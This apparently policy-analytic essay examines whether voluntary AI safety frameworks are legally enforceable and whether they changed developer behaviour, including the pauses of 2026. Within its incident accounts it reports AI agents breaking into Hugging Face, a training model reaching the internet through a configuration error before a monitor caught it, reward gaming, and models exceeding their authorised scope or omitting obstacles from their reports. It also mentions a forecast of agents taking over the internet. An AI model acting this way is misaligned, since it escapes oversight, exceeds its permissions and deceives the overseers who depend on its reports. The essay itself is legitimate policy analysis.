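Bonta's office could also sue under SB 53 over false statements about a framework. But the two claims described in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) rest on older law on unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. These claims let the state challenge much more than OpenAI's account of its framework. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

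A private plaintiff in Hawaii has asked for something closer to direct enforcement. In the Scientific American essay *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff describes a request to pause OpenAI's products in Hawaii until the company implements its published safety framework and restores its promise to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. This is also a public nuisance claim. A private person bringing one usually has to show a special injury that the rest of the public has not suffered, and a general fear of future AI is unlikely to be enough.

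Arkansas has asked a court to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This remedy resembles a pause commitment. Judges usually fit an order to the harm a plaintiff has proved, so evidence that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice would not easily justify stopping work on an unreleased model. An Arkansas judge may also hesitate to control research in California.

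Even if no judge orders a pause, the states could get some of what they want through settlements. In August 2026 Meta settled state claims over its social networks for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children. A settlement with OpenAI could make parts of its framework binding, so that the company would need the states' consent to weaken those parts.

### Securities law

Investors are another group of potential plaintiffs when a company sells shares to the public. In October 2026 Anthropic published its filing for an initial public offering, and Asianet Newsable cited a report that the offering could raise $100 billion or more. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

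Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of fact, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. The fact must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Investors rarely have to prove they read the statement. Since 1988 courts have presumed reliance for widely traded shares, because the market price reflects what the company has said publicly.

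Claims over share-offering documents are easier to win. If the documents contain a material falsehood, buyers don't have to prove that the company intended it or, usually, that they relied on it. Suppose investors buy $100 billion of shares, and the price falls by 5% when they learn that safeguard X was missing. They would lose $5 billion, 5,000 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

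Suppose a company's offering documents say that it does not release dangerous models without a particular safeguard. If it had already released one without it, investors would have a strong case because the statement was false. If it did so a year after the offering, the statement may have been true when investors bought their shares. They would then need evidence that the company never intended to keep the promise, such as a message from an executive planning to launch without the safeguard. If the company announced a change to the policy before the release, investors who bought after the announcement would have a weak claim, because the change was already public.

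Companies often defend such cases by arguing that a statement was puffery, so vague or boastful that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected claims that the insurer Cigna had misled investors with general statements about its integrity and its efforts to follow the law. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors in the coal company Massey Energy could point to its published accident rates as well as its general claims about safety. A judge let their case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A promise not to release a model unless a stated condition is met is much more specific than "Safety is core to our mission," which resembles Cigna's language.

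A company may also present its safety claim as an opinion, such as by saying it "believes" the risk is low. It could still be liable if it didn't hold that belief, or if it made the opinion misleading by leaving out facts such as a failed test. It also can't rely on a warning that it "might" release a model without a particular safeguard if it has already done so. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found.

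Securities law is a weak way to enforce safety promises because it protects investors rather than the public. If a company releases a model without a safeguard it promised, sales rise and nothing goes wrong, the share price may go up and investors will have no loss to recover, even though the public bore the risk. If a catastrophe followed, investors could sue over the fall in the share price, but most of the victims would not own shares.

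### What directors owe

Delaware's courts, which decide many of the most important American corporate cases, let shareholders sue directors who fail to oversee a company. The directors' duty of oversight is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a healthcare company. Shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* said this was possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

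Some cases do get past the early stages. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, although the company sold only food. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled a similar case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

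An AI company would resemble Blue Bell if its board never asked whether safeguard X was ready and a disaster followed. If a safety officer told the directors that X was missing and they did nothing, shareholders could argue that the directors had ignored a warning. But *Caremark* mostly concerns compliance with the law, and judges rarely punish directors for taking a business risk. Breaking a purely voluntary promise may be only a business risk. SB 53 strengthens the shareholders' case because it legally requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

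Revising the framework would protect the directors almost completely. If they heard the arguments, decided that X was no longer worth the delay and approved the new text, shareholders would have trouble calling that bad faith, even if the decision was terrible.

Directors also depend on what managers tell them. Florida alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them. Directors who receive false information have not consciously ignored a warning. Delaware's courts have held since 2023 that executives have oversight duties too, so shareholders can sue executives as well as directors. But in 2022 OpenAI's board governed a non-profit, which had no shareholders.

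Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so now is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This makes it easier for directors to justify delaying a launch to comply with the company's safety framework, but does little to force them to. The people affected cannot sue to enforce the balance, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest.

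Only fairly large shareholders can bring such a suit. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, which would be $30 billion worth in a company valued at $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A public offering would let many more investors sue, although they might well argue that the company was being too careful.

OpenAI has additional obligations because it began as a non-profit. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still complicate or halt its plan to restructure, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). The terms they secured the following month require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. They also let a safety committee halt a release that OpenAI's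 own thresholds would allow. OpenAI cannot drop these terms by publishing a new framework, so they are probably the closest thing to an enforceable safety promise that existing corporate law has produced. But they depend on the committee being willing to use its power, and on state officials being willing to step in if OpenAI ignores the committee.

### The reward for being vague

All three kinds of law are easier to use against a company that has made specific promises, so they give companies another reason, on top of SB 53, to word their frameworks vaguely.

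Suppose a company would gain $30 million of extra business by promising to use a specific safeguard, but there is a 20% chance that it will want to launch before the safeguard is ready. If it would launch anyway, and breaking the promise would cost it $400 million in damages and fines, the expected cost of the promise is $80 million. The company does better by promising "appropriate safeguards", even if that brings in no extra business.

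Companies have less reason to avoid specific promises when they can easily revise them. A company that can escape most of the liability by publishing a new text before a launch risks little by making a specific promise, but the promise then gives customers and the public little protection. A law that slowed revisions would make promises more reliable, but it would also give companies a stronger reason not to make them.

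Vague wording doesn't protect a company from all liability. A claim to have "appropriate safeguards" would still be false if the company had none. Consumer law also forbids unfair practices, whatever the company has said. Under the test in the Florida Attorney General's complaint, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Negligence and public nuisance claims don't require a broken promise either. But all three kinds of claim usually require proof of actual or likely harm, which is much harder than showing that a promised filter was missing.

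Defenders of legal enforcement can answer that the law should specify what companies must publish. Investors can sue over false accounts, but a listed company can't avoid such suits by reporting only that its revenue was "strong", because the law requires figures. A legislature could require each company to name the safeguards for each danger in its framework and report how often testers got past them. In the example, a $100 million fine for leaving out the safeguard would make the vague promise more expensive than the specific one, which costs $50 million on average after subtracting the gain from extra business.

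Current state laws only partly require a company to say exactly what it does, because a developer in California can still cover the required topics in general terms. If legislators required more detail, a company could commit to a weak filter it had already installed. That promise would be specific, true and easy to keep, but the model might still help someone make a weapon. A publication rule can make a company describe its filter exactly, but a minimum standard for the filter would have to come from another source.

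Liability for false reports about past actions creates less of this problem than liability for promises. A company knows whether it tested a model on 3 May, so it has little reason to be vague about that unless it is hiding something, but it can't know whether X will be ready next year. A law could punish false reports strictly while giving companies some protection for honest plans that fail, as long as they disclose the failure before the launch. The company in the example would then have to tell customers, investors and regulators that X was missing while they could still object.

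## How much have frameworks changed what developers do?

A developer can keep every promise in its framework even if the framework changed nothing about what it does. Suppose a company promises in March to have a filter against biological misuse by June, and delivers it on time. If its engineers had already planned to do this, the promise made no difference. Suppose another company makes the same promise and delivers three months late, but would never have built the filter without the promise. An auditor would fail only the second company, although its framework is the only one of the two that made anyone safer.

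### Putting limits on the effect

For a single safeguard, the counterfactual effect is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the chance that a company installs the safeguard if it has a framework, and p₀ is the chance that the same company would install it without one. Nobody can observe both, because a company either has a framework or doesn't, but other evidence can narrow the range of plausible values.

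Suppose p₁ is 90% for the biological filter. Each row of this table adds an invented finding to the ones above it.

| What we learn | Possible values of p₀ | Possible effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | −10 to 90 |
| The framework did not make the filter less likely | 0% to 90% | 0 to 90 |
| 40% of developers without frameworks install such a filter, and this company cares at least as much about safety as they do | 40% to 90% | 0 to 50 |
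| Before it had a framework, the company installed such filters in 70% of comparable launches, and nothing else has made it more careful since | 40% to 70% | 20 to 50 |

The effect could be negative in the first row because a framework might draw engineers away from the filter to work on something else.

If the company did install the filter, we can also estimate the chance that the framework was the reason. This chance is the effect divided by p₁, as long as the framework never stops a company from installing a filter it would otherwise have installed. In the last row, the chance is between 22% (20 ÷ 90) and 56% (50 ÷ 90), so even with fairly good evidence, we couldn't say whether the framework was more likely than not the reason.

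The effect also depends on when we measure it. If the company would have installed the filter four months later anyway, we would find a large effect in June and none by December. Having the filter four months earlier could still matter a great deal if the model was dangerous.

In these terms, Holden Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 safeguards is a claim that p₀ was low for strong resistance to jailbreaks. As the last row shows, checking that claim would require records from before the framework and some assurance that nothing else had changed, but a great deal else changed in 2026.

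### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of voluntary promises by AI companies. It scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments the Biden administration secured from 2023 onwards. Those commitments were broader than safety frameworks and included promises on watermarking and research into social problems.

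The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company let outside experts attack its models before release. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

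| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Inflection AI signed early, in July 2023, but scored 36.7%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list at 0% in the introduction and 100% in the detailed results. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

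The companies averaged 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and half of them scored 0%. A company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, but a reward for reporting flaws only works if people know about it. The low scores on reporting are therefore better evidence of inaction than the low scores on security.

High scores can be just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, but half of them got most or all of the points automatically because they made no models that produced sound or images. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models.

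The scores also reveal little about timing, because part of the researchers' search went back to the start of 2023 and a company could earn a point for something it did before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed their conduct. They praise Anthropic for publishing a page that matches its actions to its commitments. Anthropic (2026) still updates such a page, but a list of actions can't show which ones the company would have taken without the commitments.

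The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise describes the effectiveness of safety frameworks as uncertain.

### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

The events of 2026 are a more direct test, because the companies delayed work that was worth a lot of money. If a company's framework explicitly required the delay, that would suggest the framework had an effect, especially if the company gave the requirement as its reason and nothing else would have led it to delay.

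| Step | Did the framework require it? | Did the company cite the framework? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities, September | It required strong safeguards, but not this one in particular | Yes | The Hugging Face breach, publicity, Anthropic's example |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Partly, once Astra might have reached Critical | Yes, together with the breach | The breach |
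| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Not explicitly | It cited its "safety standards" | Another agent getting online |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It set no clear pass mark | It cited its "safety standards" | Product quality, publicity |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, August | No | No | Its own incidents, OpenAI's example |

Another explanation for OpenAI's conduct is that California's SB 53 may have given the company a legal reason to act on a Critical finding.

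#### Restrictions on Astra

The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a framework changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, which suggests that the government had not ordered it.

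In its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified the safeguards the model needed. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and some work on Astra had continued. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical and was writing new security requirements, but a strict reader of the framework might have expected all work on Astra to stop.

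OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for release. At first, the company limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Restricting access to trusted users was one of the safeguards the framework suggested, but OpenAI could have chosen others. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

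Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. So OpenAI did more than publish a reassuring document, but it might have accepted the same disruption without a framework.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities and gave selected partners access for defensive work instead. It said explicitly that its RSP had not required this. Since Anthropic restricted a model that was very good at hacking without a rule requiring it, another developer might well have done the same, especially a few weeks after its own agents had broken into another company.

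So p₀ for some kind of restriction on Astra was probably high. The framework may have had more effect on when OpenAI acted and what it disclosed. The framework had defined Critical in advance, so testers knew which result to report. Within a day, OpenAI announced its concern about a model it had not yet released. Without a defined level, staff could have spent weeks arguing about whether the results were alarming.

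#### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down in the summer: the Hugging Face breach and evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

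The order of events suggests the breach was the main cause. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August, so that finding can't explain the first stop, though it could explain why some work stayed on hold longer.

The breach also exposed a gap that the framework had not closed. OpenAI says the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack, but it had run the agents without them in an evaluation. Its monitoring also did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools. The framework did require protection against misaligned models with High cyber abilities if OpenAI used them internally on a large scale. Whether or not that requirement covered the evaluation, OpenAI extended the monitoring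 only after the breach, and it described its new approach as going beyond the framework.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. A monitor caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian account of the system OpenAI now uses to stop models within 35 seconds. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety post. The pause resulted from monitoring that OpenAI had expanded because of an earlier incident, and had little to do with the framework's wording.

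#### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to trace to a rule. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. The framework treats a model's obedience to instructions as a possible safeguard but sets no minimum score for it.

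Customers also dislike these faults. A business would not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and describes its work inaccurately, even if it posed no risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have held the model back to protect its product, or because another embarrassing incident had occurred days earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its published results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1. It may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell, because they don't know the shelved model's scores or what standard OpenAI applied.

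#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and stopped outside cyber evaluations of those models for a time. Anthropic attributed both steps to incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and did not say that the RSP required either step.

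OpenAI's example evidently influenced Anthropic. Anthropic began reviewing its old evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. It then found an incident from April that it had missed for about three months. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause like OpenAI's. In mid-August, before that disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic's own pause was probably already under way by then.

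In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The old pause commitment might not have helped either, because an if-then commitment can't stop a company whose tests miss the triggering condition.

Some of Anthropic's earlier steps are more interesting, because the summer's incidents can't explain them:

- In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards.
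- In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them.
- That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

The security work resembles what Anthropic hoped to achieve with its public goals. The company writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of the goals will need large efforts across departments. But it attributes the April effort to the growing capabilities of its models and its own heavy use of AI agents, not to the Roadmap. Managers who saw those dangers could have moved the engineers without a published goal. Anthropic also had a practical reason to take the other two steps, because a model that games its rewards has not learned to do the task.

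The RSP's effect on disclosure is easier to see. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a 186-page Risk Report that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The RSP required Anthropic to publish the report, but California law did not. Anthropic might have disclosed the model without the RSP, but few companies would volunteer so much detail about a product they weren't yet selling.

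#### Two frameworks, one response

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development in some circumstances, while Anthropic had removed its general pause commitment. Yet both companies paused part of their training within weeks of discovering similar incidents. This suggests that the incidents influenced the decisions to pause more than the wording of either document did.

This doesn't show that frameworks had no effect, because both companies had worked under them for almost three years. Their staff had practised testing for dangerous abilities and had channels for reporting concerns, which may have made it easier to stop. To separate the effect of the frameworks from that of the incidents, we would need to see how a developer that had never had a framework responded to a similar breach.

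### Why early adopters look better

Such evidence could come from comparing developers that adopted frameworks early, late or not at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs early, most others followed around or after the Seoul deadline of February 2025, and a few, such as Mistral AI, still had none at the end of that year.

The early adopters probably have stronger safeguards on average, but they may have adopted frameworks because they already cared more about safety. Suppose safety-minded companies install a filter 90% of the time and other companies 30% of the time, and frameworks have no effect on either group.

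| | Share of safety-minded companies | Share that install the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Early framework | 80% | 78% |
| Late framework | 50% | 60% |
| No framework | 20% | 42% |

The early adopters look 36 points better than the companies without frameworks, although the frameworks did nothing. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar in their own data. Both the July and September groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers thought the July signatories' business practices probably fitted the commitments better to begin with.

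Differences in capability also distort the comparison. The companies that adopted frameworks first also built some of the most capable models, so they needed safeguards against dangerous abilities sooner. A developer whose model can't help anyone make a weapon may have no filter because it doesn't need one.

A fairer method would compare changes over time. Suppose the share of early adopters with a safeguard rose from 50% to 80% after they published frameworks, while the share among companies still without a framework rose from 20% to 40%. The early adopters gained 30 points and the others 20, so the frameworks might account for the 10-point difference. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally fast without frameworks, which may not be true if the early adopters were already investing more in safety.

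The Seoul deadline could help with that problem. A company that published a framework mainly to meet the deadline is less likely to have timed it to match safety improvements it was already about to make. If its testing or security changed sharply just afterwards, the framework would be a plausible cause, and if neither did, that would be evidence against an effect.

Even a good comparison would involve very few companies. King and Lenox could study thousands of chemical factories, whereas twelve AI developers had frameworks at the end of 2025. With groups of three or four, one unusual company can change the result. State laws now also make new comparisons harder by requiring the largest developers to have frameworks, so the most useful evidence probably comes from 2023 to 2025.

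### Records that would narrow the estimate

Dated records of internal decisions would be the most helpful evidence of whether frameworks changed what developers do. If a company approved the budget for a filter before anyone proposed a framework, the framework did not cause that decision. If managers rejected the filter as too expensive, then approved it a week after a lawyer pointed out that the framework required it, that would be strong evidence that the framework had an effect. The FTC's investigation and California's lawsuit against OpenAI might uncover some of these records, although their purpose is to establish whether the companies broke the law.

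Researchers also need a list of launches that companies cancelled or delayed, including those they never announced, because a study of public releases will miss a framework's effect if it stops a model before anyone outside has heard of it. In November 2026, more than two dozen people described concerns about unreleased models to Axios. Some of the models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the interviews. Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety. The list would have to include the reason for each decision, since companies also drop models that are too expensive or not very good.

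Spending on safeguards would show how much a promise cost to keep. A company might announce a new safety team but fill it with people who were already doing the same work. Comparing the staff and computing power devoted to safeguards before and after a framework took effect would show whether the total had grown. The comparison would also need to cover related work, in case the company had funded a better filter by cutting other research.

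Interviews with staff could help explain why the figures changed. So far, the most detailed account comes from Karnofsky, who helped design the policy he was assessing. It would be useful to interview product managers who wanted an earlier launch, because they know what stopped them and have less reason to overstate the framework's effect. Engineers could say whether they had started work on a safeguard before the rule existed.

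People's memories tend to change once they know the outcome, so it would be best to ask some of these questions in advance. Before each launch, a company could have staff write down how likely it would be to install each safeguard without the framework. Their answers would still be guesses, but nobody could adjust them later to fit what happened.

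## Who supports and who opposes voluntary frameworks, and on what grounds?

Better records would settle only part of the argument about frameworks. Two people could agree that a framework made a company install its biological filter a year early and still disagree about whether frameworks are good policy or a distraction. Their disagreement would probably be about how large the risk of catastrophe is, whether the public can trust companies to act on it, whether a good law is attainable soon, or whether slowing down makes people safer or lets someone else take the lead.

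A person's position depends on the combination of answers. Someone who thinks the risk is large and a law is years away may support a framework that she would reject if Congress were about to vote on something better. People who think the risk is tiny see little value in a framework, even if the company keeps every promise in it.

| Camp | Risk of catastrophe | Trust in companies | Good law soon? | Slowing down |
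|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates who want frameworks to lead to law | Large | Limited, so outsiders must check | Yes, if it builds on existing practice | Helps when a model may be dangerous |
| Safety advocates who want a halt | Very large | Very little | They demand a ban whatever its chances | Not enough |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Large and growing | Not enough to do without law | Perhaps, with voluntary standards meanwhile | Helps, but they reject a full stop |
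| Accelerationists | Exaggerated | More than in regulators | Most laws would do harm | Delays the benefits and helps rivals |
| Free-market writers | Manageable | Fairly high, with private audits | Flexible self-regulation is better for now | Not their main concern |
| AI ethics critics | Speculative next to present harms | Very little | Necessary, with the public involved | Misses the main problem |

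### Safety advocates

Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger promoted voluntary frameworks in 2023 partly as a step towards legal requirements. The Center for AI Safety also wanted legal requirements but had less faith in voluntary frameworks. It warned in 2024 that profit motives can erode safety practices even at companies with the best intentions. It also cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors who had concluded that AI companies can't govern themselves.

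A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries agreed that binding law would be much stronger, but thought the Center underrated how hard it is to abandon a promise. Large organisations can easily create a new team or procedure but struggle to change it afterwards. That may help explain why Anthropic kept its classifiers when it dropped its pause commitment, though the classifiers also cost far less than a pause would have.

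Other advocates want AI development to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compared merely slowing down to easing off the gas in a car that is heading for a cliff.

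Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a law requiring approval for each model would share the main defect of a voluntary framework.

A test that reliably predicted a model's dangers would weaken the case for a halt. The case for frameworks as a first step would be weaker if companies' promises led campaigners or legislators to stop pressing for laws.

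### What the leading companies wanted in September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer defended voluntary action as sufficient. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, argued that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices were no longer enough. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal.

OpenAI followed on 9 September. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reported that OpenAI still wanted voluntary standards,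 but as a complement to government oversight.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described OpenAI's support for regulation as a reversal, because the company had resisted regulation and now endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against. At least one of these bills would require little of OpenAI. Diario TI points out that SB 813 sets up a way to recognise independent evaluators but does not make developers hire them.

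A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. Frameworks rarely contain such a specific forecast. The period ends in September 2027, but the absence of such a takeover by then would not refute him, because he was predicting only what agents could do.

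Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

He also defended voluntary standards as a stopgap. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that laws take time, so companies should agree on standards in parallel, with evaluators inside each company to check them. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported the essay.

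Some of the pressure came from employees. Amodei's essay links to their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and uses its title to describe his own goal. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, suggesting in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together and noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Of the five companies' positions, Meta's comes closest to a pure defence of voluntary action, in which each company decides when to wait. That position would look much weaker if a company kept going despite clear warnings from its own tests.

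Google's support for pacing is hard to connect to anything it did. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Pacing in Amodei's sense allows such releases, because it means taking enough time to make each model safe rather than halting releases.

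### Can outsiders believe the companies?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about trust. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC (a political spending group) that was trying to override state AI laws. Although a president's donations are not company policy, OpenAI had just promised to support state legislation until Congress acted, so the donations give sceptics a reason not to rely on statements alone.

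Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks Anthropic's leaders say sensible things but lobby for something else. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation. To test this, he proposes that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

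Amodei described that bill at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share-offering documents also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

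The evaluators inside the companies were supposed to help with this problem. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a law requiring risk reports would stop a company from gaming the reports. Amodei concedes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

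### Who gains if a company waits?

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question is useful because China's participation would remove only the first reason.

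Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. He therefore combines pacing with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft and copying.

Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. These reactions are hard to reconcile unless the plan's export limits would slow China more than pacing would slow the United States. Nobody has published a good estimate of either effect. An estimate showing that the American lead would survive a delay would answer the most common objection to waiting.

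### Accelerationists and free-market writers

Accelerationists think that faster AI development does more good than harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. On this view, a framework can give a speculative danger official status. A company might list biological weapons as a threat, get an unclear test result and announce that it can't rule the danger out. Newspapers might report this, and legislators might write the danger into law.

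Parts of that story are accurate. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards before it had shown that its model needed them, and California's legislature cited the companies' frameworks when it passed SB 53. But the alarm in 2026 came mostly from actual break-ins. Accelerationists could reply that careless testing caused the break-ins, which calls for better security, not slower progress. They would find it much harder to dismiss a controlled trial in which a model helped novices complete the steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen.

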